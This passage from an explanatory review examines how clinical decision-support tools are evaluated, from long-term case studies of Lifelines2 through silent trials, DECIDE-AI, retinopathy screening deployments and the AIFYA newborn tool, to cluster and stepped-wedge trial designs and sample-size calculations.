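Another study failed because of a limitation in the tool. Greg Marchand, an emergency doctor, wanted to find injured patients whose haematocrit, the proportion of blood made up of red cells, had dropped by more than 25% within a day of admission. The hospital supplied records of 7,801 patients. Lifelines2 could show whether a result was low or normal but could not calculate a percentage drop, so the doctors were uncomfortable judging its search results. Wang decided not to add numerical search because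 other researchers had already worked on this and it would have contributed less to his dissertation. Marchand moved on to other work, and nobody completed the study.

Both failures would be hard to find in a laboratory. A researcher writing test questions for Lifelines2 would naturally have chosen ones about categories, since the program handled them well. Marchand's question came from his patients, and the program could not answer it.

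The program also revealed errors in the hospital's data. When doctors in the second heparin study aligned records by time of death, seven patients appeared to have received prescriptions after they died. All the prescriptions came within an hour of death, so the team concluded that the drug database had probably recorded them late. Wang later obtained better data.

### Patients who moved between wards

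In another case, Phuong Ho, a physician at Washington Hospital Center, learned to use the program himself. He wanted to count "bounce-back" patients, who moved to a lower level of care and then needed the higher level again within 48 hours. Hospitals use this count to check the quality of care because such patients may have left intensive care too soon.

The existing ways to count these patients were slow or unreliable. An automatic quarterly report missed anyone admitted to hospital before the quarter began. Ho and his colleagues could write a script in Excel, but this took half a working day and gave figures they did not trust. Reading each record by hand took five to ten minutes, so 500 patients would take roughly 40 to 80 hours.

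With Lifelines2, Ho and Wang searched for five sequences of ward moves, such as intensive care, then an ordinary ward, then intensive care again. They aligned the records at the middle move and selected the patients who moved back to a higher level of care within 48 hours. For July to September 2009 they found 19 bounce-back patients among 576 (3.3%), which was within the range the hospital expected. Ho could review patients who had exceeded the limit by a minute or two and decide whether to include them. Wang doesn't report checking the 19 against a full reading of the records, so the count's accuracy is uncertain.

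Ho next searched for patients who went first to intermediate care and needed intensive care within 24 hours. Nurses had complained that such cases were becoming more common, which might mean that staff were underestimating how ill patients were on arrival. Ho saw in the records that some of these patients had gone to an ordinary ward in between, so their first placement was probably not the cause. Others had already been in intensive care, which made them bounce-backs. He excluded both groups.

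After looking at the results, Ho's colleagues thought the hospital probably did not need to change how it assessed new patients. A 2011 journal article by Wang and colleagues corrected the thesis's figures for this search, so Ho's colleagues had probably seen faulty numbers. The case is still useful because it shows how Ho arrived at his definition. A written test case would have supplied the definition, so nobody would have seen that the obvious one was wrong.

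Ho met Wang about every two weeks for five months. By the end, he could do most of this search alone in minutes, although he had trouble finding one of the filters. "I think about clinical problems in terms of alignment now," he told Wang, adding that none of his coworkers did. Long-term case studies are meant to detect this kind of change, but it happened to one doctor, whose job included testing new technology.

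### Counting insights

Case studies produce detailed stories that are hard to compare. *An Insight-Based Methodology for Evaluating Bioinformatics Visualizations* (Saraiya, North and Duca, 2005) proposed a way to measure what people discover with a display. It defined an insight as a participant's individual observation about the data. Participants think aloud while exploring freely, and the researchers record each new observation and how long it took to reach.

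An expert in the subject then scores each insight from 1 to 5 for its value. A remark that one gene is active in one experiment gets 1 or 2, and an insight that creates, confirms or contradicts a hypothesis gets 4 or 5. The scorers also judge whether the insight is correct, whether it suggests a new line of research, and whether it gives a broad overview or a specific detail. Researchers ask participants at the start what questions they have, so they can separate answers to those questions from unexpected findings.

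The scores matter because a plain count gives trivial remarks as much weight as important ones. For example, if a doctor using one display makes ten observations worth 1 point each, and a doctor using another makes three worth 5 points each, the first display produces more insights but the second has the higher score, 15 points to 10.

Saraiya and colleagues used the method to compare five programs for analysing gene activity. They recruited 30 volunteers with biology degrees and gave each one a program they had never used. Six people used each program, two per data set, so differences between individuals could easily hide differences between programs. Shneiderman and Plaisant report that the researchers had difficulty motivating the volunteers, whose insights were of modest interest.

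In 2006, the same group published a longer study, which followed the analysis of a biological data set over months, from the raw numbers to the final insights. Researchers running a long study have to decide when to ask what people have learned, because an insight can come hours or days after someone closes the program, as Preim and Joshi point out. They also note that the number of insights depends on the analyst's knowledge, motivation and creativity, which is a problem if each display has only a few users.

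A high score for insight doesn't show that a clinician will make better decisions. The finding that patients with positive antibody tests stayed longer would score well because it supported a hypothesis. But it didn't help the doctors identify which of those patients really had HIT, which they needed to know to treat them differently.

### Medical displays since then

HCIL continued to use MILCs to evaluate displays of events over time, in medicine and other fields. Its guide lists 13 studies in John Guerra Gomez's doctoral thesis, many of them in chauffeur mode, 10 in Sana Malik's, and three in Fan Du's 2018 thesis. Du's partners worked with confidential data, such as student records, so they reviewed his descriptions before he published them, and he had to keep the case summaries general. This arrangement allows studies of people who could not otherwise take part, but gives readers little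 detail for checking claims that the tool helped.

Other evaluations of record displays, such as those of VIEWER and AICare, have been shorter and more controlled. This makes it easier to compare a display with an alternative, but harder to find out whether clinicians still use it a few months later.

The iatroX evaluation covered 16 weeks, but it was not a long-term case study because it did not record what particular clinicians were trying to do or whether they succeeded.

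Preim and Joshi describe a closer parallel from surgery, in which Joshi and colleagues built a display that combined different kinds of brain scan with the position of the surgeon's instruments and of electrodes in the patient's brain. Over two years of work with surgeons and operating-room technicians, they found that the lighting in the room affected how well staff could use the display, a problem that a test in an office would have been unlikely to reveal. They designed a version that responded to the lighting, and surgeons and technicians continued to use the system. This is Joshi's own account, and it includes no results for patients.

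### Did the tool make the difference?

It is reasonable to claim that these studies explain how a tool helps and why it fails, but harder to claim that the tool caused a participant's success. Shneiderman and Plaisant acknowledge that new results from colleagues, a change of management or an idea from another researcher can all contribute to a successful project.

Preim and Joshi note that volunteers are often more comfortable with technology than average, and that participants often stop early. The people who finish are therefore likely to be those the tool suited best. Ho's success with Lifelines2 could mean that it is useful to most hospital doctors, or only to the few who have time to learn it.

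The developer's involvement is a bigger problem in Wang's cases. He prepared data, added features on request and often operated the program. Its logs contain 426 sessions of real use, but none in July or August 2009, when he was away on an internship. This gap suggests that use depended on Wang's help, which a hospital buying the software would not have, although the doctors may have had no need for the program that summer.

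The heparin study also had no comparison group. Its doctors had cleaned records, a database administrator who knew how to extract them, and about six hours of help from a computer scientist. With the same help and ordinary statistical software, they might have reached the same conclusions, and perhaps tested them more rigorously. Shneiderman and Plaisant say that case-study researchers should state such rival explanations in advance and gather evidence on each. For instance, Wang could have given the cleaned records to an analyst who did not use Lifelines2.

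Running several cases helps somewhat. Wang found that people valued alignment in work as different as a study of graduate students' progress and a police analysis of phone calls in a drug ring, so the feature is less likely to have suited only one person's habits. His logs also support this, since users aligned records in 87% of sessions. But the logs include sessions in which Wang operated the software himself, and recruiting more volunteers does not make them typical users.

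Failed cases are more informative than additional successes. The two heparin studies used the same program and similar data, and differed mainly in the question and how much time the doctors could spend. The haematocrit study showed a limit of the software. From these results, a hospital could predict that Lifelines2 would work poorly for a busy doctor with a question about percentages, and then test that prediction.

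An outside observer can notice when a developer describes events too favorably. Plaisant was a second observer in the heparin study, but she had helped invent the method and sat on Wang's dissertation committee. An observer with no stake in the software or the thesis would be more convincing, especially one who also interviewed the people who dropped out.

Controlled experiments can test part of what a case study suggests. Wang ran one on alignment before most of his hospital cases and found that alignment made people up to 60% faster at tasks that depended on the order of events. Another feature drew bars to show how long a diagnosis or treatment lasted, and people made more errors with the bars in one task. His doctors might never have noticed those errors in their own work, where nobody knew the right answers.

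A similar experiment could test the whole program after a case study. Ho's bounce-back search would suit it well, because the rule is precise and reviewers could identify the true bounce-back patients by reading every record. Researchers could randomly assign doctors who had never met the developer to use Lifelines2 or Excel, and compare how many bounce-back patients each group found, how many other patients it wrongly included and how long it took.

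## How can a tool be tried safely in a working clinic?

An experiment on written cases can't show whether a clinic's internet connection is too slow for a tool. Researchers have to run the tool during patient care to find out, and wrong advice could harm patients. They limit this risk by testing in two stages. In a silent trial, they run the tool on live patient data and hide its outputs from the people giving care. In an early live evaluation, a small number of clinicians use the outputs under close supervision.

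### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the software receives each patient's data as it would in normal use and produces its prediction or advice, but clinicians treat the patient without seeing it. Researchers store the output and later compare it with what happened. In *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, a model at London's Great Ormond Street Hospital predicted on admission how long each heart patient would stay. It ran silently for six months in 2024 and covered 1,052 admissions.

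Stored records include test results that reached the ward hours after the doctor needed them, so a model can do well offline by using information it would not have had in time. According to *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, a 2026 review, silent evaluation tests whether the inputs arrive reliably, whether the pattern of missing data changes, and whether delays or the number of alerts would make the tool impractical. A hospital can count the alerts each nurse would have received per shift and adjust the cut-off before any nurse receives one.

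Accuracy is also easier to interpret in a silent trial than after launch, because staff don't see the warnings and so can't distort the results by responding to them.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children that caught a complete failure in a model for infants with hydronephrosis. In this condition, the kidney swells because urine doesn't drain properly. Some cases resolve on their own and others need surgery. To tell them apart, doctors repeat ultrasound scans every three to six months for several years, and some children also have painful tests with catheters and radiation. The model used the ultrasound images to estimate whether a child would need surgery, and the researchers hoped it would spare some children those tests.

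The researchers had chosen a cut-off meant to catch 90% of the kidneys that needed surgery. The table shows the results for the version that used only images.

| Test | Scans | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored images | A fifth of 1,643 | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial | 523 | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| The same scans, after a change to the image files | 523 | 0.84 | 99% | 26% |
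| Second silent trial, after retraining | 711 | 0.92 | 99% | 52% |

In the first silent trial, the model flagged every scan. The researchers initially suspected a change in the patients, who averaged 35 weeks old, compared with 61 weeks in the original data. But giving the model each child's age and the side of the affected kidney raised the AUROC only to 0.51. They then noticed that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. When they saved the new images as JPEGs and ran the model again, it recovered most of its accuracy.

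The second silent trial is the fairer test of the repaired model, because the researchers had used the first set of scans to find the fault. In it, the model flagged about half of the kidneys that did not need surgery. Given the mix of scans, only about one in five flagged scans came from a kidney that needed surgery.

Kwong and colleagues also compared the model's performance across groups of children. Sensitivity was above 90% in every group that had cases, including 100% for girls. But only six scans in the second trial came from girls who needed surgery, so a model that caught little more than half of such cases could plausibly have flagged all six by luck.

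A research team entered the images by hand, so this trial did not test an automatic connection to the hospital's systems. It also could not show whether doctors would trust the model enough to cancel a test, because the doctors treating the children did not see its predictions, as in any silent trial.

Researchers have no agreed way of running silent trials. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that a global review found huge variations in how researchers ran them and what they measured. Saying that a tool "passed a silent trial" therefore means little unless the researchers explain how the data reached the tool, how many patients had the condition, and what they compared the outputs with.

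### Early live evaluation and DECIDE-AI

Once clinicians can see a tool's outputs, it can affect care. The main guideline for reporting studies at this stage is DECIDE-AI, which Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues developed with 151 experts from 18 countries (*Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, 2022). Its checklist of 27 items, 17 of them specific to AI, covers whether the tool is useful on a small scale, whether it is safe, how people work with it, and what a larger trial will need. DECIDE-AI is a standard for reporting, so a study can follow it completely and still be poorly designed.

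Under the guideline, researchers should describe the tool's users as carefully as its patients, including how they recruited and trained the users. The experts agreed that users count as participants in the study, because a user's experience can affect how well a tool works.

Researchers should also state how they defined and looked for significant errors, including wrong advice, software or equipment faults, and user mistakes. For each error, they should report how often it occurred, its apparent cause, whether anyone could correct it, and its possible effect on patients. In a newborn unit, for example, the log might include a wrong dose recommendation, a tablet computer that lost its connection, and a baby's weight that a nurse entered in the wrong units. Under the guideline, researchers should also report how often users departed from the tool's advice, and why.

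The experts disagreed about whether researchers may change a tool during the study. Changes during a large comparative trial make the result hard to interpret, because different patients receive different versions. At the early stage, Vasey and colleagues accept changes if researchers make them safely and report when and why they made each one and what happened afterwards. The aim is to have a fixed version ready for the trial.

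A comparison group is optional under DECIDE-AI. Vasey and colleagues argue that early studies are usually too small to show whether a tool improves care, and that researchers can often estimate the likely benefit from other data. Omitting the group is reasonable when the purpose is to find faults, but it leaves the cause of any improvement during the study unclear.

Before starting a large trial, researchers need to know how long users take to learn the tool, since early cases may not represent its normal performance. They also need to know uptake, because it strongly affects how many patients the trial needs. Suppose advice raises the share of patients who get the right treatment by 10 percentage points when clinicians read it. If they read it in 34% of cases, close to the average in the review by Kouri and colleagues, the benefit across all patients is 3.4 points. The number of patients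 needed is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the effect, so this trial would need more than eight times as many patients as one where every clinician read the advice.

### Google's eye screening in Thailand

The best-known early study in real clinics, which came before DECIDE-AI, tested a Google model that detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes if it isn't caught early. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), Thailand had about 4.5 million patients and only 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist elsewhere, which could take ten weeks to produce a result. The model could detect the disease with more than 90% accuracy and, in principle, give a result in under ten minutes.

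Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses who used the model at eleven Thai clinics. Google's team had designed the model to reject unclear images, because grading them would have lowered its accuracy. But the clinics had limited resources, and nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. The model rejected more than a fifth of the images.

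Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses were frustrated, particularly when they could see no sign of disease in the rejected image. Some spent time retaking or editing images to get them accepted. The software also had to upload each image for processing, and several clinics had slow connections. One morning, when patients had been waiting since six, a nurse said that "for the first two hours we could only screen 10 patients".

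An accuracy score calculated only on the images a model grades would leave out all of this. If 50 people attend a clinic and the model rejects the images of ten, it could be right about the other 40, and those ten would still have to travel for a second appointment, whether or not they had the disease.

Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, reports that the team changed the procedure during the study. Eye specialists began to review each rejected image alongside the patient's records, and patients were no longer referred automatically. This spared some people an unnecessary trip without changing the model. Beede also reports that the tool let nurses identify a positive result immediately and refer the patient sooner.

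### What later deployments found

A deep-learning model that screens for diabetic retinopathy stayed accurate in Thai clinics, where regional retinal specialists also read every image as a safeguard. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, studied 7,651 patients at nine primary-care sites. The model caught 91.4% of sight-threatening cases and the specialists caught 84.8%, with almost identical specificity. The sites referred 31.5% of patients, including those with ungradable images or poor eyesight as well as those with signs of disease.

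The tool has since screened more than 600,000 people in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, checked a random sample of 4,537 patients against the judgement of three ophthalmologists. The model caught 97.0% of severe cases with a specificity of 96.4%, and it graded the few it missed as moderate, so those patients were still referred. These figures may be somewhat high because the researchers, many of whom worked for Google, kept only images on which all three ophthalmologists eventually agreed, which probably removed some of the hardest ones.

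The Indian clinics took up to three photographs of each eye and used drops to widen the pupils if none was clear enough, but the model still classed 20.9% of patients' images as ungradable, compared with 13.1% for the ophthalmologists. Among patients over 60, it rejected about a third. Brant and colleagues note that a hospital could in principle lower the quality threshold, and they leave the best balance between accuracy and extra referrals to future work.

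A referral helps only if the patient attends the appointment. Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues (2026), in *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways*, pooled six studies of different screening tools and found that patients were 1.89 times as likely to attend after AI screening (confidence interval 1.18 to 3.03). They rate this evidence as low-certainty because results varied widely between studies and unfavourable ones may have gone unpublished. Several clinics had also added phone calls, text reminders or education, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the AI. In one of the six, a later Thai study of Google's tool, 58.3% of images were ungradable. In the AI group of that study, 89.1% of referred patients attended, but they had also received automatic reminders.

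A randomised trial in Rwanda, also among the six, gives better evidence about why attendance might rise. An AI tool graded everyone's images, and patients who needed a referral were randomly assigned to hear immediately or three to five days later. Attendance was 51.5% among those who heard immediately and 39.6% among the others. The gain came from getting the result sooner, so a slow connection or a rejected image would remove it.

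Google's results don't apply to other companies' products. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, a 2025 study of several tools in India, found sensitivities from 59.7% to 97.7%.

### AIFYA in Kenyan newborn units

AIFYA is a language-model tool for newborn care, separate from the AI Consult assistant at Penda Health's clinics. It runs on a tablet and uses a version of GPT-4 adapted to Kenya's national newborn protocols. Staff enter a baby's vital signs, gestational age and other observations, and the tool produces a checklist of recommendations. Kuria, Kamau and colleagues (2026) followed DECIDE-AI when they evaluated it in rural Bungoma County from September 2024 to June 2025 (*Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols*).

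Supervision took several forms. A clinician had to acknowledge, change or reject each recommendation before going on, and the software logged the choice. Each recommendation linked to the relevant page of the protocol. The software also checked that doses fell within a set range and warned of dangerous signs. The 50 health workers who used the tool had taken a two-day course and scored at least 80% on a test. Trained colleagues then coached them and new staff at work.

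The paper is inconsistent about the size of the study, giving two, three or four facilities and either 550 or 532 newborns. Its table of patients lists three hospitals and 532 newborns, 452 of them (85%) at one hospital, so the results mostly come from that hospital.

Two neonatologists reviewed the tool's recommendations for 118 cases, and a third settled disagreements. They rated 88 recommendations (75%) correct, 18 (15%) partly correct, meaning safe but incomplete or not the best option, and 12 (10%) incorrect, meaning potentially unsafe or against the guidelines. Kuria and colleagues chose the cases to cover common conditions and a range of difficulty, so the 10% can't be applied to all 532 newborns. They stress errors in complex dosing, especially for extremely premature babies, but 40 complex dosing cases had the same percentages in each category as the whole set.

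The reviewers found that 113 of the 118 citations (96%) supported the recommendation. Since only 88 recommendations were fully correct, at least 25 had a supporting citation but were incomplete or wrong. This makes the link to the protocol a weaker safeguard. A nurse who opens the right page may still not notice that the dose is wrong for a very small baby, and in the dermatology experiment, physicians who thought a source supported wrong advice usually followed it.

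The most useful safety figure would be how many of the 12 incorrect recommendations clinicians rejected. The software logged those decisions, but the reviewers assessed only the tool's recommendations. The study therefore shows that the tool sometimes gave potentially unsafe advice, but not how often clinicians caught it.

### What AIFYA's figures can support

Some of the results are useful without a comparison group. The tool ran in ordinary newborn units for ten months, and staff completed 35% of sessions without an internet connection. The 12 incorrect recommendations also revealed specific faults, and the developers used the findings to refine the dosing software.

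Other figures are hard to interpret without a comparison group. The odds that staff followed the protocols rose by 5% a month, which compounds to about 55% over nine months. But the staff had just taken a refresher course on the protocols and knew researchers were watching. Kuria and colleagues say the trend can't be attributed to the tool. A comparison with a similar hospital that received the same course and coaching, but no tablets, would have shown how much adherence improved without the tool.

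The median time from a baby's triage to the first recorded decision was 23 minutes and stayed stable throughout the study. Kuria and colleagues take this as a sign that the tool caused no delays, but they needed to time decisions before the tool arrived to rule out a delay that began on the first day.

The paper also describes adoption as high but does not report how many newborns were eligible, so uptake is unknown. The 532 cases work out at about one per trained worker per month, though the true number may be higher because the study counted only babies whose parents consented to the use of their data. In a survey of 33 of the workers, 30 said the tool was useful, and 17 named over-dependence on technology as their main concern about AI.

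These results justify a controlled trial, as Kuria and colleagues recommend. The study was too small to assess deaths or complications, so it does not support the claim in the paper's discussion that the findings highlight the tool's safety.

### How often do tools reach this stage?

Many decision-support tools in emergency medicine have not been tried in a working clinic. Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, found 23 studies, and 20 gave enough detail to classify their evaluation. Eight of the 20 (40%) had a live or prospective evaluation, and seven (35%) relied only on past records. Four asked for people's views or studied how they worked with the tool, two assessed the tool after launch, and one used a simulation. These add up to more than 20 because some studies used several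 methods.

The 40% probably overstates how often developers test emergency tools on current patients, because Saleem and colleagues looked specifically for studies about putting tools into practice. Their search ended in February 2025, so the review misses most recent work on language models. "Live or prospective" can include a tool whose outputs no clinician saw, so fewer than eight studies may have tested how staff responded.

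Some models keep their accuracy on live data. In one reviewed study, Lupei and colleagues tested a risk model across 12 hospitals and found an AUROC of 0.87 on later patients' records and 0.85 in real time. But Saleem and colleagues found that successful adoption depended less consistently on the model's accuracy alone than on building the tool into the electronic record, fitting it to the staff's work and involving clinicians.

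## Which trial designs can show that a tool improves routine care?

An early live evaluation can show that a tool runs in a clinic and reveal its obvious faults. To find out whether the tool improves care, researchers have to estimate what would have happened to similar patients without it. For a new drug, they usually do this by randomising patients. But a decision-support tool acts through clinicians, who each treat many patients, so randomising patients can give the wrong answer.

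### Why randomising patients often fails

Suppose a hospital tests an antibiotic adviser by switching it on for a random half of each doctor's patients. A doctor who is told that one patient with a mild chest infection doesn't need a broad-spectrum drug may remember the advice and prescribe the narrower drug to a similar patient in the other half. The comparison group then gets some of the tool's benefit, which trialists call contamination. If it gets half the benefit, the measured effect is half the true one, and the trial needs about four times as many patients to detect it.

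To avoid contamination, researchers can randomise clusters, such as clinics or hospitals. *PLUS-IS-LESS project*, the protocol for a Swiss trial of an algorithm for deciding when chest infections need antibiotics, gives contamination as a reason for using clusters. In the trial, no physician uses the algorithm before or while providing usual care.

A trial at the University of Pennsylvania's cancer clinics suggests how large the carry-over can be. In *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians*, Manz, Parikh and colleagues (2020) tested prompts for serious-illness conversations, in which clinicians and patients discuss the patient's prognosis and priorities. Software estimated each patient's risk of dying within 180 days, and clinicians received reminders about the patients at highest risk. In the longer follow-up, *Long-term Effect of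 Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations*, Manz, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that conversations also rose among patients the software had not flagged, from 0.9% of visits to 3.0%.

The 2020 report suggests that the reminders got clinicians used to thinking about prognosis. Weekly emails comparing each clinician's total number of conversations with their colleagues' may also explain part of the rise, since the totals covered all patients. Either way, if the researchers had randomised each clinician's patients, the comparison group would probably have improved too.

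Randomising patients can still work when clinicians have nothing from the tool to carry over to control patients. The Rwandan eye-screening trial used software to grade everyone's images and randomised only how soon each patient received the result.

### The main alternatives

Each alternative design suits a different question.

| Design | Who gets the tool, and when | Question it suits | Main weakness |
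|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster-randomised | Chance assigns clinicians, wards or hospitals to the tool or to usual care | Is care better with the tool than without it over the same months? | Needs more patients, and enough clusters |
| Stepped-wedge | Every cluster starts without the tool and adopts it in random order | Does the tool help, if the organisation intends to give it to everyone? | Changes over time can look like effects of the tool |
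| Cluster crossover | Each cluster works both with and without the tool, in random order | Does a tool help if its effect starts and stops quickly? | Clinicians can't unlearn what the tool taught them |
| Rapid randomised comparison | Software randomly shows different versions of an alert | Which version do staff respond to best? | May not show whether any version helps patients |
| Before-and-after or interrupted time series | Everyone gets the tool from a certain date | Did care change when the tool arrived, if randomising is impossible? | Other changes may have happened at the same time |

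According to NEJM Journal Watch, researchers tested the CONCERN nursing alert in a cluster-randomised trial of 74 hospital units in two health systems, with about 60,000 admissions. In units with the alert, 0.55% of patients died in hospital, compared with 0.95% in the others, or one death fewer for every 250 patients. AI Consult was also tested in a cluster-randomised trial in Kenya.

### What clustering costs

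Patients in the same cluster tend to have similar outcomes, because they share a clinician, a neighbourhood or a ward's habits. Each extra patient from the same cluster therefore adds less information than a patient from a new one. Researchers allow for this by multiplying the sample size by the design effect:

Design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC

Here *m* is the number of patients in each cluster. ICC is the intraclass correlation coefficient, the share of the outcome's total variation that comes from differences between clusters. It is 0 if patients of the same clinician are no more alike than patients of different clinicians, and 1 if all of a clinician's patients have the same outcome.

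Suppose researchers hope that a tool will cut deaths from 2.0% to 1.5%. They accept a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real (the power). If they could randomise patients individually, the number they would need in each arm is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

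The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen significance level and power. With *p*₁ = 0.020 and *p*₂ = 0.015, *n* is about 10,800. If the researchers randomise clinicians with 90 patients each and the ICC is 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 89 × 0.01 = 1.89, so each arm needs about 20,400 patients.

Recruiting more patients per clinician helps less and less:

| Patients per clinician | Design effect | Patients per arm | Clinicians per arm |
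|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.29 | 13,900 | 464 |
| 90 | 1.89 | 20,400 | 227 |
| 300 | 3.99 | 43,100 | 144 |
| 900 | 9.99 | 107,900 | 120 |

This trial needs at least 108 clinicians per arm (10,800 × 0.01), however many patients each clinician sees. A hospital with 60 doctors could not run it alone, even with ten years of records.

Researchers have to estimate the ICC before the trial, and an estimate that is too low can leave the trial too small. If the true value were 0.05 instead of 0.01, the design effect with 90 patients per clinician would be 5.45, and each arm would need about 58,900 patients. Researchers also have to check how an earlier study calculated its ICC. Some published values, including the 0.17 for pneumonia deaths in the trial described below, come from models on the log-odds scale. For uncommon events, these values are usually larger than the one the formula needs.

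### Stepped-wedge trials: the cancer prompts

Hospitals often plan to give a tool to every ward but can't train everyone at once. A stepped-wedge trial uses this delay by randomising the order in which wards or clinics start. In any month during the rollout, some have the tool and others don't yet, so researchers can separate its effect from changes that affect them all.

The cancer trial had eight groups of clinics. None received the prompts for the first four weeks. Two more groups, chosen at random, then started every four weeks, so all eight had the prompts from week 17. Once their group started, clinicians received the weekly email, a list of up to six high-risk patients due the following week, and a text message on the morning of each of those visits unless they opted out. During the control periods, the software still scored patients but did not show clinicians the results, so the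 researchers could compare flagged patients with those the software would have flagged.

Over 40 weeks and 20,506 patients, the share of high-risk visits with a recorded conversation rose from 3.4% to 13.5%. The unadjusted odds of a conversation were more than four times as high with the prompts, but the odds ratio was 2.62 after Manz and colleagues adjusted for the clinic group and the four-week period. A simple before-and-after comparison would therefore have exaggerated the effect.

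Adjusting for clinic group was important because there were only eight groups, too few for chance to balance well. In the first 20 weeks, gastrointestinal cancer clinics accounted for 5.1% of the control visits and 19.9% of the visits with prompts.

A stepped-wedge trial loses its comparison group once everyone has the tool. Manz and colleagues report that conversations stayed at nearly four times the starting rate for six months, but after week 17 every clinic had the tool, so later results can only be compared with earlier ones. Follow-up ended in April 2020, when the pandemic was disrupting cancer care.

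### Stepped-wedge trials: the pneumonia tool

In Utah, the hospital group Intermountain Healthcare introduced a pneumonia tool at 16 hospitals in six groups, two months apart, but did not randomise the order. The tool took data from the electronic record and advised doctors on diagnosis, tests, antibiotics and whether to admit the patient. Dean, Vines and colleagues (2022) studied 6,848 emergency patients at these hospitals in *A Pragmatic, Stepped-Wedge, Cluster-controlled Clinical Trial*.

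Deaths within 30 days fell from 8.6% before the tool was introduced to 4.8% after. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.62 (confidence interval 0.49 to 0.79). This effect is much larger than most decision-support trials find, so it matters whether the study design can show that the tool caused the drop.

Patients in the later period were younger, with a median age of 63 instead of 68, and fewer had heart or kidney disease. Dean and colleagues calculated that, given how ill the patients were, deaths would have fallen from 7.8% to 6.4% anyway, which explains 1.4 points of the 3.8-point fall. They found similar odds ratios when they included only the 12 months or only the 6 months before and after each start date, which makes a slow trend a less likely explanation for the rest.

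Other results raise doubt about how much of the fall in deaths came from better care. Prescribing that followed the guidelines rose from 83.5% to 90.2%, and the first antibiotic came about eight minutes sooner, which are modest changes for such a large fall in deaths. Doctors also sent about half as many patients straight to intensive care (6.1% instead of 13.5%). If they had reserved intensive care for the sickest patients, the death rate there should have risen, but it fell from 15.0% to 7.4% after adjustment. Possible explanations are that care improved a great deal or that later patients were less ill in ways the severity scores missed. Dean and colleagues suggest that less ill patients might do better away from hospital wards and intensive care because they avoid the hazards of a hospital stay.

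The researchers had an ethical reason for not randomising the order. An earlier study had found fewer deaths at hospitals with the tool, and they had promised to give priority to the hospitals that had gone without. They acknowledge that this choice may have affected the results. With a random order, the later hospitals would have waited less than a year, and the result would have been much more convincing. Arabi and colleagues randomised the order when they tested another kind of alert that might save lives, electronic sepsis screening on hospital wards. Critical Care Reviews summarises their 2025 trial, which had a stepped-wedge cluster-randomised design.

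### Crossover trials and rapid comparisons

A cluster crossover trial switches whole wards between working with and without the tool, just as crossover experiments on written cases switch individual clinicians. Each ward is compared with itself, so differences between wards matter less and the trial can be smaller. The design suits a tool whose effect disappears when it is switched off, such as a display that shows laboratory results faster.

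A crossover trial does not suit a tool that changes clinicians' habits. If the cancer clinics had used the prompts for two months and then stopped, some clinicians would probably have continued to think about prognosis, which would have made the prompts' benefit look smaller than it was. Researchers can leave a washout gap between the two periods, but nobody knows how long it would need to be.

A rapid randomised comparison tests versions of a tool that is already running. The software randomly assigns each clinician or patient to one version of an alert and logs the response. If staff act on 10% of alerts with the current wording, a hospital would need about 1,800 alerts per version to test whether a new wording raises this to 13%, before allowing for clustering. At 100 alerts a day across both versions, this would take about five weeks. The same system can test whether alerts help at all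 if one group of patients gets no visible alert.

Staff may respond more often to a louder alert without making better decisions, so a higher response rate can't prove that the new version is better for patients. Comparisons are also more useful when researchers test the parts of a tool separately. Manz and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell which of their email, list and text messages had worked.

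*Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer*, a later cluster trial on the same kind of conversation, tested some of the components separately. It compared prompts to clinicians, prompts to patients, both together, and an active control, meaning a group that received a different intervention instead of nothing. Within six months, 11.2% of control patients had a recorded conversation, compared with 11.5% when only the clinician or only the patient received a prompt and 14.1% when both did. The hazard ratio for both prompts, which compares how quickly conversations happened, was 1.55, with a confidence interval from 1.00 to 2.40, so the evidence for the combination is weak. The clinician prompt alone had no detectable benefit over the active control, possibly because the control group was already receiving the measures that produce most of the achievable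 gain.

### Choosing what to count

A tool usually changes process measures more than patient outcomes, so trials that use process measures can be smaller. Detecting the rise in guideline prescribing that Dean and colleagues saw would take about 400 patients per arm if researchers could randomise individuals. Detecting the fall in deaths from 2.0% to 1.5% would take 27 times as many.

A process measure is enough when earlier trials have shown that the process improves health. If a vaccine prevents deaths, a trial of a vaccination reminder can reasonably count vaccinations. A trial needs more than a process measure when the link between the process and health is uncertain, or when the tool could do harm elsewhere, for example by taking up clinicians' time.

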